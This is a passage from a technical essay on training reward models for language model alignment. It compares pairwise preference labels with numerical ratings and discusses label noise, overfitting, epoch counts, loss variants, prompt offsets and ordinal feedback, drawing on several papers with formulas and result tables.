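Flips at small $|z|$ barely lower this average, so Bradley-Terry flips lower it less than the same number of flips spread evenly. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, 10% of the labels are flipped and $c$ is about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a constant flip rate of 10% and 0.80 without flips. If the standard deviation is 1, about 32% of the labels are flipped and $c$ is 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a constant rate. In Muthukumar and colleagues' proof, the flips affect survival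 only through this average, so the regimes should be the same for Bradley-Terry labels, although the theorem as stated doesn't include them.

Because label flips depend on the gap between rewards, the spacing of the rewards also matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network to score 16 synthetic items from Bradley-Terry comparisons. They then replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the narrowest gaps. When comparisons were few, the network learned the order considerably better with the evenly spaced scores, but the advantage shrank with more comparisons. The advantage was greatest on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

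Flips of this kind can even reveal the scale of the rewards. If raters prefer one response 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two responses' rewards is 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the expected Bradley-Terry loss recovers every such probability, provided that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class of reward models can represent it. A model that fits each observed comparison exactly loses this information. If the data contain only one vote on a pair, the model treats a preference that 73% of raters share as certain. Its reward gaps also grow without limit as training continues.

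Errors that depend on something other than the reward gap are a more serious problem. If raters tend to choose the longer response whatever its quality, the remainder $e$ is correlated with length. The model then gives weight to length, and more data make that weight more precise instead of averaging it away. Ratings can have the same bias, so which label is better depends on whether comparing or rating is more prone to it.

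### Pairs that share responses

The theorem assumes independent examples, but preference data often break this assumption because raters compare several responses to one prompt in many combinations. Four responses give six pairs, but only three of the six feature differences are linearly independent, and the other three are sums or differences of those. Even pairs that share only one response are dependent. If the features of A, B and C are independent given the prompt, each feature's difference between A and B has a correlation of one half with its difference between A and C.

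A linear model can fit exact reward gaps on all three pairs of A, B and C, but it can't exactly fit labels of +1 and −1 on all three. The binary-label fit that the theorem describes therefore doesn't exist for such data.

Using each response in only one pair avoids the difficulty but wastes comparisons. Lee and colleagues study how much extra responses per prompt help when the model fits differences between ratings. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, they prove an error bound in which the term for rating noise shrinks as the total number of responses grows, while another term shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Their result is not about interpolation, but it is a reason not to count six comparisons of four responses as six independent examples.

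Training pairs may also differ from the pairs on which the model will be used, whereas in the theorem both come from the same distribution. Pukdee and colleagues trained their linear reward layer separately on four preference data sets, all with pairwise labels and the same number of pairs, and tested it on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a strong reward model. The accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback's own pairs, 78.4% for one of the other sets, and 74.0% and 74.8% for the two that concentrate on safety. This spread of eight percentage points is as large as most of the differences between labels in the table for 529 pairs, so a developer might gain as much by choosing the right pairs as by choosing the right label.

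### Noisy, bounded and coarse ratings

The theorem favours ratings too much because it assumes their real-valued labels are exact. Actual ratings contain errors and are limited to a scale with only a few grades. Independent errors, like flipped pairwise labels, raise the ranking error at a given sample size but don't change its limit as the sample grows.

The same correlation can be used for rounding and clipping, but the calculation is then a heuristic, because the proof covers only one kind of distortion, taking the sign. Suppose that true rewards have a standard normal distribution and that raters assign grades from 0 to 4 with no error except rounding, with boundaries at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. About 27% of random pairs then receive equal grades, but the correlation between the rating gap and the true gap is still 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an error-free comparison. Ties occur mostly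 between responses that are close in quality, and in the remaining pairs the size of the gap carries more information than its sign alone.

This advantage depends on raters using the whole scale. If they give only two grades and split the responses evenly between them, half of all pairs are tied and the correlation falls to 0.80, the same as for comparisons. If nine responses in ten get the top grade, the correlation falls to 0.58, and comparisons are clearly better. The table lists these cases and the number of pairs needed in each, relative to exact gaps, when survival is small.

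| Label on each pair | Correlation with true gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward gap | 1 | 1 |
| Gap between five-grade ratings | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Comparison without flips | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Gap between two-grade ratings, even split | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Comparison, 10% Bradley-Terry flips | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| Gap with noise as variable as the true gap | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Comparison, 10% flips at a constant rate | 0.64 | 2.45 |
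| Gap between two-grade ratings, nine in ten at the top | 0.58 | 2.92 |

Either kind of label can generalise better, depending on how raters behave. Only the figures in the last column depend on which regime the features are in, because they assume small survival.

### Shrinkage under either label

For reward modelling, the theorem implies that shrinkage alone does not change how a model ranks responses, whichever label it was trained on. Pukdee and colleagues state the general condition that a model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. If the model shrinks every gap to a fraction $\mathrm{SU}$ of its true size, its error is $1-\mathrm{SU}$ times the true gap, which is always smaller than the gap. Only contamination can push the error past that limit, and it does so first for pairs that are nearly equal in quality.

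For a developer who already has ratings, this affects how to test the model more than how to label the data. A reward model fitted to ratings may rank held-out pairs well even when its mean squared error on held-out ratings is close to that of a constant prediction, so that error alone is not enough reason to discard the model or replace the ratings with comparisons. In the example with 148 million features, the ranking error was 6%, and reducing the ratings to comparisons before training would have raised it to 8%.

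## Do reward models in use fit their data exactly?

Most developers stop training a reward model well before it fits every training label, often after it has seen each pair once. The argument for pairwise labels assumed that the model fits every label.

### How long developers train

*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes training for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, as common practice for reward models. It cites six earlier papers that trained for one epoch and four that had strong results with two or more, with one paper in both lists. Its own experiments used one, two and three epochs.

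The practice of training reward models for about one epoch goes back to early work on RLHF, including Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, in which developers found that the models began to overfit after that point. More recently, *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, reports that its reward models memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The developers instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, followed by a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. The resulting model scored 92.7% on RewardBench.

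Other developers stop training when a loss or accuracy curve flattens. In *FLOORA* (2026), which trains language models for architectural design, the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs rises over the first few thousand steps and then levels off. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) allows up to 256 epochs but stops once the training loss has changed by less than 10% in three successive steps. This is a loose test of convergence, because a loss that falls as $1/t$, as the Bradley-Terry loss eventually does on consistent pairs, would pass it after about a dozen steps.

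None of these figures is a training accuracy. In a single epoch, the model scores each pair before training on it, so even the accuracy logged during training is effectively a held-out accuracy. To find out whether the model fits its data, the developer would have to score all the training pairs again after training. Even without that check, a model that has made one small update per batch and ranks about 80% of new pairs correctly is unlikely to rank every training pair as labelled.

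### What happens when training continues

Once a model has put a pair in the labelled order, it can lower the Bradley-Terry loss further by widening the reward gap. On held-out pairs, wider gaps make the model overconfident. Suppose it ranks 80% of them correctly and gives every pair a gap of the same size $g$. The average loss is then

$$0.8\,\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.2\,\log(1+e^{g}).$$

This loss is smallest at $g=\log 4\approx1.39$, where it is 0.50 and the model's confidence of 80% matches its accuracy. At $g=5$ the ranking is the same, but the loss is 1.01, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every pair even odds. So a report that a reward model overfits after one epoch is of little use unless it specifies whether the loss or the ranking got worse. *Command A* describes a collapse in performance, which seems to be more than a change of scale.

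Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for where the wider gaps come from inside the network. The reward is the dot product of the linear layer's weights, $W$, and the network's hidden state, $h(x,y)$. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the gap is therefore

$$\|W\|\;\|h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\|\;\cos\theta ,$$

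where $\theta$ is the angle between $W$ and the difference of the hidden states. They found that $\|W\|$ stays close to its initial value of 1. Its gradient is small early on because the two hidden states are nearly equal, and small later because the loss on each pair has almost vanished. The gap therefore has to grow through the hidden states. In their measurements the distance between the two hidden states rose steadily during training, and it rose much more for some pairs than for others. They regard this uneven growth as the main cause of what they call over-optimisation, in which accuracy improves on data like the training set but stalls or falls elsewhere.

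### The robustness experiments

Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback. They labelled every pair with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and treated its scores as the true reward. They tested the trained models on other responses to the training prompts, on new prompts, on responses from four language models not used to generate the training data, and on responses from new language models to new prompts.

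They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with several alternatives. The hinge loss is zero once the reward gap reaches a set size. A normalised loss divides the gap by $\sqrt{r(x,y_c)^2+r(x,y_r)^2}$, so larger rewards alone can't reduce the loss. Another loss adds terms that push the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down, which should make over-optimisation worse. Their own proposal adds a penalty on the average reward in each batch. The table gives accuracy for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. The accuracies in the last three columns are converted from the published rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) with the formula $(1+\tau)/2$, which assumes no ties.

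| Loss | Training prompts, other responses | New prompts | New language models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Hinge | 81.1% | 80.5% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Normalised | 77.9% | 77.9% | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Extra push on each reward | 80.3% | 80.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with batch penalty | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

Accuracy barely drops on new prompts, so there is little sign here that the reward model memorised its prompts. It drops by more than five percentage points on responses from new language models. Part of that drop may come from harder comparisons. The training responses came from models as different as Pythia-12B and GPT-4, while the four new models are all fairly small, so their responses may be closer in quality. Label noise can't explain the errors, because the same gold model labelled the training and test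 pairs.

The batch penalty adds less than one point in every column. Hong and colleagues report larger gains for larger models. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda m^2,\qquad m=\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r(x_i,y_{i,c})+r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big).$$

They describe this as a penalty on extreme rewards, with a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. That would be the gradient of the average squared reward, but the formula squares the average reward, $m$. The gradient of $m^2$ with respect to any one reward is $m/B$, the same for every response in the batch. If the preferred response's reward rises by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 1, the penalty doesn't change, so it doesn't directly limit reward gaps. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the squared overall mean reward plus $1/B$ times the variance, across pairs, of the pair's average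 reward. It therefore discourages the shifts between prompts that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores. This may well keep hidden states from growing, but not for the reason they give.

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on Skywork-Preferences, which has about 80,000 pairs, and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on hard pairs was 55.7%, compared with 47.8% for a model trained without it. Accuracy on easy pairs was 81.9% instead of 88.4%, and overall accuracy was almost identical, at 70.0% and 70.1%. Another group trained the model without the penalty, so other differences in training could matter. But among the penalised models, accuracy on hard pairs also rose with the strength of the penalty, from 47.9% to 52.1% to 55.7%. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs is the better predictor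 of how well a language model trained on the reward performs, so the gain on hard pairs may be worth the loss on easy ones.

They also trained language models on both kinds of reward. The gold reward stopped improving halfway through training with the plain Bradley-Terry model but kept rising with the penalised one. In a second run, with the larger reward models, the penalty cut the average response length from 2,180 to 1,337. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.4% to 9.0%, a relative increase that the abstract reports as a "7% increase in win rate".

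### Giving every pair a finite target

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the same failure as predicted preference probabilities approaching 1 under the Bradley-Terry loss. Their model takes $N$ example comparisons as context and outputs a utility and a confidence for each response. For two responses, these define a Beta distribution over the probability that the first is better. Its mean, $\mu$, is the usual logistic function of the difference in utilities, and the confidences determine how narrow the distribution is. Their loss rewards a high probability for the observed preference and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda/N$, for moving away from a uniform distribution.

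With a uniform prior, they prove that the loss on a single pair is smallest at

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda},$$

which corresponds to a utility gap of $\log(1+N/\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the best probability is 0.917 with one example comparison and 0.994 with 16, and the gaps are 2.4 and 5.1. *Command A* caps its gaps more simply, by using 0.999 instead of 1 as the target probability for its best-quality pairs. The cross-entropy loss, the general form of the logistic loss, is then smallest at a gap of $\log 999\approx6.9$.

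Hong, Tang and Wang conclude that a finite optimum is guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation. This is too strong, because for a given $N$ the optimal gap is the same for every pair, including mislabelled ones. A network with enough capacity could still fit every mistake, with a gap of 5.1 in the wrong direction instead of an ever-growing one. In effect, the penalty gives each pair a fixed numerical target, as the squared loss does with labels of +1 and −1. It limits confidence on the training pairs but does not determine how the model ranks the responses in new pairs.

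Their results fit this reading. On RM-Bench the model reached 70.8% with 64 example comparisons, against 70.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the standard deviation across its four runs was 1.0. The penalty made a clearer difference to calibration. To test this, they reversed the preference in a share of the example comparisons, then measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversal. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for Bradley-Terry training in the same format, 0.25 for the new loss without its penalty and 0.10 with it. They too trained for only one epoch (512 updates), and the predicted probabilities on training data rose throughout.

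### How far the linear theory reaches

Reward models with only a linear layer trained on frozen features are the closest to the theory. But a linear layer on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 features can match arbitrary numerical labels on at most 4,096 pairs, and if the pairs are randomly labelled, it is unlikely to order them all correctly once there are more than about twice that many. *RewardBench 2* trained on sets of 80,000 and 270,000 pairs, which are too large for a linear layer on those features to be overparameterised.

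A fully fine-tuned model could probably fit nearly any preference data set if trained for long enough, but its features change during training. Most of the change may even be in the features, since Hong and colleagues found that the length of the head's weight vector stays almost the same while the hidden states grow. Their learning rate may partly explain this. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it was at most $2\times10^{-6}$, and one pass over 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps. If they used an Adam-type optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, a head weight could change by at most about 0.0008 in one pass, or 5% of its typical initial size.

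Stopping early matters less to the comparison of labels than one might expect. Consider a linear model trained from zero with the squared loss averaged over examples. After $t$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the weight along a direction in which the training features have variance $s$ has reached a fraction

$$1-(1-\eta s)^t$$

of its value in the exact fit. With $\eta=0.1$ and 50 steps, this is 99.5% for a variance of 1 and 4.9% for a variance of 0.01. The model has learned the strong features and has hardly begun to use the weak ones, where an exact fit would store the raters' mistakes. The weights are still a linear function of the labels, though, so comparisons act like noisier reward gaps whether or not the model fits them exactly.

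### What the maximum-margin classifier minimises

If a developer does train a linear model on comparisons until it converges, the direction approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Shamir analyses it in the setting of his regression results, a few ordinary features plus a high-dimensional tail, and doesn't need every pair to be a support vector. Let $\psi$ be the preferred response's ordinary features minus the rejected one's. As the data and, much faster, the dimension grow, the weights on the ordinary features approach the $v$ that minimises

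$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\max(0,\,1-v\cdot\psi)^2}{\|\text{tail}\|^2}\right].$$

This is a weighted squared hinge loss. A pair adds nothing to the loss once its gap reaches 1, whereas the squared loss would penalise the model for gaps above 1. Whether overfitting is benign then depends on whether minimising this loss also gives few ranking errors.

The model should usually still rank new pairs correctly when some labels are flipped. Suppose all tails are equally long, there is one ordinary feature, and the better response always has one unit more of it. If raters flip a share $\nu$ of the labels, the weight on that feature at the minimum is $v=1-2\nu$. Flipping 40% of the labels reduces the weight from 1 to 0.2, but the model still ranks every new pair correctly. Shamir proves that if a linear model could order the data perfectly without the flips, almost any distribution of the ordinary features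 allows benign overfitting at some positive flip rate. Under stronger assumptions, such as a mixture of symmetric distributions, overfitting is benign at any flip rate below one half.

The exceptions occur when preferences go against the usual pattern on pairs with large feature differences. Suppose the feature is length, and the preferred response is one unit longer in 90% of pairs but ten units shorter in the other 10%, because raters reject bloated answers. The minimum is then at a weight of $v\approx-0.009$. The model scores shorter responses higher and misranks 90% of pairs, while any positive weight would misrank only 10%.

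Proofs of benign overfitting in non-linear networks cover much simpler data than preferences between texts. Shamir cites a 2022 result by Frei and colleagues for two-layer networks, where the examples come from two well-separated groups. If the order within each pair is random, preference data also form two groups, one for each label, but these probably overlap a good deal. In the experiments with ArmoRM, the smallest model misranked about a fifth of the pairs even though no labels had been randomly flipped.

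### Changing the loss in real networks

Hui and Belkin's comparison of squared and logistic losses in neural networks predates most work on reward models. It used the same class labels with both losses, so it provides no evidence about whether raters should compare responses or score them individually.

Hong and colleagues' table is a more direct test of how changing the loss on fixed comparisons affects reward models, although it doesn't include the squared loss. The Bradley-Terry and hinge losses differ by at most 0.4 percentage points in any column. The normalised loss scores about three points lower in every column, so the choice of loss can matter even when the labels are the same. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches a fixed size, so its similar results to Bradley-Terry suggest that letting the gap grow without limit does little harm to ranking, at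 least for a model of this size.

### Where real features fall

None of this shows whether a reward model's features lie in the intermediate regime. The closest measurement is the effective rank that Hong and colleagues report for hidden states. They divide each singular value of the hidden-state matrix by the sum of all the singular values, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. Like the effective ranks in the theory, this gives weaker directions less weight. For the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. For the penalised model, it was about 33.5 on both. They interpret the unpenalised model's increase as a sign of overfitting, but don't compare the spectrum with the boundaries of the regimes.

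These numbers are far below what the equivalence of the two losses requires. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu's condition requires an effective rank $R_0$ much larger than the number of pairs, which is about 80,000 here. $R_0$ uses the squares of the singular values and can't exceed the entropy-based rank, so it is at most about 23 for these hidden states. However, the hidden states include whatever all responses to a prompt have in common, which cancels when two responses are compared. The differences between responses could have a much flatter spectrum, but their rank still can't exceed 4,096.

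To tell which regime a reward model is in, a researcher would need to know the spectrum of those differences and which directions carry the true reward. Human labels give only noisy evidence of those directions, but a gold model such as ArmoRM can score any number of responses, so a researcher could estimate both. Until someone does, it is unclear which regime, if any, describes reward models in use.

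## What a comparison cancels and what a binary label discards

For a reward model that doesn't fit every training label, the choice between comparisons and ratings depends on their bias and variance at a given sample size. Replacing two ratings with a pairwise label means subtracting one from the other, which cancels whatever they share, and then keeping only the sign of the difference, which discards its size. Lee and colleagues study only the subtraction. They assume the developer already has numerical ratings and ask when fitting the differences between them leads to better decisions than fitting the ratings directly. Both methods use squared loss.

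### Offsets shared by a prompt's responses

In their model each of $m$ prompts has $k$ rated responses, and the expected rating is

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x).$$

The developer's set of candidate reward functions contains $f^*$, but $b^*$ can be any prompt offset, meaning a shift in ratings shared by all responses to one prompt. For example, raters might give low marks to every response to a question with no good answer, or one harsh rater might have marked all the responses to a prompt. Only $f^*$ determines which response to a prompt is best.

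Eight responses give 28 pairs, but the squared loss doesn't have to be computed pair by pair. Fitting all the differences is equivalent to subtracting the prompt's average error from each response's error. The average rating of a prompt's responses therefore has no effect on the fit. This helps if the average mostly reflects the offset, but wastes information if the developer could also learn something about $f^*$ from it.

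A small example quantifies both effects. A developer has ratings for two responses to each of $m$ prompts. Every response has one feature $\phi$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and its rating is $\theta\phi$ plus the prompt's offset plus rating noise. The offset has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and both are independent of the features. The developer wants to estimate $\theta$.

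Pointwise least squares averages $\phi s$ over all $2m$ ratings $s$. Each product equals $\theta$ plus an error of variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. These errors are uncorrelated, even within a prompt, because the two features have independent signs. The variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

For differences, only about half of the prompts help, because in the other half the two features are equal. Where they differ, half the rating difference gives $\theta$, up to sign, with an error of variance $2\sigma^2/4=\sigma^2/2$. Averaging over $m/2$ prompts gives a variance of

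$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Differences are thus better when $\tau^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$, that is, when prompts' offsets vary more than the raters' noise.

Suppose the developer now keeps only the sign of each difference. If the noise is Gaussian and $\theta$ is small compared with it, a sign carries $2/\pi$ as much information about $\theta$ as the difference does. (This is the square of the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ by which binary labels weakened the interpolating fit.) The variance rises to $\pi\sigma^2/(2m)$, so the signs give a lower variance than the original ratings only when $\tau^2$ exceeds $(\pi-1)\sigma^2$, or about $2.14\sigma^2$.

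The table gives the variances in units of $\sigma^2/m$. The last column is for a method that makes the best possible use of the ratings.

| $\tau^2/\sigma^2$ | Ratings | Differences | Signs of differences | Best use of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.75 |
| 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.92 |

The last column is better because prompts with equal features still carry some information. Their average rating shows whether responses with $\phi=+1$ get higher marks, although the offset adds noise. Fitting differences discards these prompts, while pointwise regression gives them full weight however noisy they are. A developer who has ratings can instead fit a random-effects model, which estimates $\tau^2$ from the data and gives these prompts the right weight.

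Signs lose more information about the size of $\theta$ when the effect is larger. When $\theta=\sigma$, a sign carries about 30% as much of this information as a difference does, because nearly all the signs agree. The loss hardly matters for ranking with a single feature, since the ranking depends only on whether $\theta$ is positive, but it can matter with several features, because the ranking then depends on their relative weights.

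More responses per prompt favour differences. With $k$ responses, the pointwise variance is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(km)$ and the variance for differences is about $\sigma^2/((k-1)m)$, so differences have the lower variance once $\tau^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(k-1)$. The offset variance $\tau^2$ must therefore exceed the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with two responses, but only a quarter of it with five.

In this example the offset only adds noise, because it is unrelated to the feature. If the two are related, the offset causes bias. Suppose that $\phi$ marks whether a response contains code and that code makes no difference to quality. Half the prompts are programming questions, and 90% of the responses to them contain code. Raters score these responses one point above average, whatever their quality. They score responses to the other prompts one point below average, and 10% of those contain code.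 Pointwise regression then gives the useless feature a weight of 0.8, and more data make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. Regression on differences gives the feature a weight of zero.

A pointwise model could avoid this bias if it had a feature for programming questions. A language model's input includes the prompt, so it may well learn offsets that depend on the prompt's content, but it can't learn how harsh a rater was unless the input also identifies the rater. So how much a large reward model gains from differencing depends a good deal on where the offsets come from.

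### What the theorems guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove guarantees that don't require an exact fit. They bound the prompt-centred squared error, which ignores offsets. Let $\mathcal F$ be a finite set of candidate reward functions that never exceed $B$ in absolute value, let $R$ be the largest possible absolute rating, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the best candidate when it has to predict the offsets too. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of pointwise regression is at most

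$$2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{22B^2+4BR}{m}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{mk}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

and, for two or more responses per prompt, the error of regression on differences is at most

$$\frac83\left(\frac{7B^2}{m}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8BR}{mk}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

The second bound has no $\varepsilon$, and its $BR$ term shrinks with the total number of ratings. In the first bound, that term shrinks only with the number of prompts. The difference matters when $R$ is much larger than $B$, as it is when offsets account for most of the spread in ratings. With the constants as proved, though, the term is smaller in the second bound only when there are at least six responses per prompt.

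Pointwise regression can pick a candidate that ranks responses wrongly over one that ranks them correctly. Suppose the two responses to a prompt have $f^*$ values of 1 and 0 and the offset is 3, so raters give 4 and 3. One candidate predicts 1 and 0, and the other predicts 3 and 3.5. The squared errors on the ratings add up to 18 for the first candidate and 1.25 for the second, so pointwise regression picks the second, which ranks the responses wrongly. The squared errors on the difference are 0 and 2.25, so regression on differences picks the first. Lee and colleagues construct a case where they prove that choosing the response with the highest predicted score after pointwise regression loses some reward with high probability, however many responses each prompt has. In the same case, the probability that regression on differences leads to any loss falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

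For linear reward models with $d$ features, neither method is always better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and given enough prompts, the bound for pointwise regression is

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}d}{m}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm z}d}{m^2}+\frac{(\varepsilon_{\mathrm a}+\sigma^2)d}{mk}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2d}{(mk)^2},$$

and the bound for differences is

$$\frac{\sigma^2d_C}{mk}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2d_C}{(mk)^2}.$$

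Here $d_C$ is the number of feature directions that vary within prompts. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}$ measures how strongly the best linear model's errors line up with the features between prompts, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm a}$ measures this within prompts, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm z}$ measures it in the worst case. The two $\alpha$ values measure how extreme the most unusual response or pair of responses is after all directions are rescaled to equal variance.

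In the variance example, $d=1$, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm x}=0$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm a}=\tau^2$, so the fourth term of the pointwise bound is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(2m)$, which equals the variance found above. But the bound also contains $\varepsilon=\tau^2$, which never shrinks, although the actual error goes to zero. This is because the proof bounds the error in the gaps by the total error, including the offsets. The $\varepsilon$ term therefore doesn't prove that pointwise regression fails. In the bound for differences, the noise term would be $\sigma^2/(2m)$, half the true variance, so that bound omits the factor of two that gives ratings the advantage when there are no offsets.

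Without offsets, the $\varepsilon$ terms vanish and the result depends on the geometry of the features. Suppose the single feature is 2 for one response in a hundred and 1 for the rest. Two random responses then differ only about 2% of the time, $\alpha_C^2$ is about 50 and $\alpha_0^2$ is about 4, so differences are at a disadvantage. A feature that describes only the prompt, and is present in one prompt in a hundred, has the opposite effect, because it cancels from every difference but raises $\alpha_0^2$ to about 50. These quantities appear only in terms that shrink with the square of the sample size, so they matter mostly when data are scarce.

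All of this assumes that each candidate's error is the same for every response to a prompt. Lee and colleagues also consider errors that depend on the response. For every sample size, they construct problems in which no learning method can keep the expected loss of reward below a fixed multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Taking differences does not remove the error that arises when no candidate can represent what raters value in a response.

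### Tests on simulated and real responses

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues controlled the offsets and the feature geometry separately. Each data set had 200 prompts with 8 responses each, and the true reward depended on one coordinate of the response. For each prompt, most responses lay on one side of that coordinate, and a parameter determined the share from the other side. Regret is the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest predicted score. The table gives the regret of pointwise regression minus that of regression on differences, so a positive number means that regression on differences did better. The offset size is relative to a true reward with a root mean square of 1.

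| Share from the rarer side | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With no offset, pointwise regression is always better, but only slightly once the data include even a few responses from the rarer side. An offset a quarter as large as the true reward erases its advantage. Pointwise regression is much better only in the first row, where no prompt has responses from both sides. Differences within prompts then contain no information about the coordinate that matters, but ratings do because the side varies between prompts. In the last row, large offsets do little harm because they are unrelated to the features.

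Developers usually don't know how large the offsets are or how often the informative comparisons occur, so Lee and colleagues suggest training on a weighted mixture of both losses and choosing the weight by cross-validation. The folds must contain whole prompts, and the held-out loss must be measured on differences, because fitting the offsets would lower a held-out loss on ratings. The mixture came close to the better of the two methods in every row except the first, where the held-out differences also contain no information about the missing comparison.

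They also tested both methods on language model responses, using 1,000 prompts from seven sources and 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. Both methods fitted a linear scorer to 3,072 fixed features, with a penalty on large weights, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 responses per prompt. On the other 200 prompts, differences gave significantly lower regret under all three reward models with 64 or more responses per prompt. With 512 responses, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. This fits the threshold of $\sigma^2/(k-1)$, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Few developers pay people to rate 64 responses to one prompt, so the result is better evidence about automatic labels than about human ones.

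Only one of their experiments uses binary labels. They turned numerical estimates of how promising each step of a mathematical solution was into preferences, then used models trained on either the preferences or the numbers to guide a search. With linear models, the search solved 16 of 100 problems using preferences and 15 using the numbers. With small neural networks, it solved 13 using preferences and 10 using the numbers. They ran the search only once for each method, so these differences could easily be chance.

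### Comparisons with more than two grades

A graded comparison, such as "slightly better", cancels the prompt offset but keeps some information about the size of the gap. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama team collected four grades of preference for Llama 3 but treated the top two as the same and dropped comparisons with the other two grades.

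Liu and colleagues give each grade a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft target in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-Z\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)-(1-Z)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big).$$

This is the usual loss when $Z=1$ or $Z=0$, and a tie has $Z=0.5$. The only assumption is that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Because the loss is linear in $Z$, every grading scale that satisfies this assumption has the same expected loss, and the scales differ only in noise.

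Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, the label can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With grades at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it can fall to 0.01.

Their main theorem states this in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random signs and appears in standard bounds on the gap between training and test loss. If a coarse label is a finer one plus an extra coin toss, as in the example, the finer label never has a higher complexity. By this measure, any scale that satisfies the assumption is therefore at least as good as binary labels, and the exact population share is best. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit.

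The assumption is also hard for raters to meet. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A rater with a mild preference may have no idea what share of people would agree. If raters use the middle grades out of caution, the average label moves towards 0.5 and the guarantee no longer applies.

In their experiments the assumption holds by construction, because they simulated the labels from a large reward model. They trained two small models on roughly 80,000 pairs, with five runs for each type of label. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench.

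| Label | Llama 1B, same data | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same data | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

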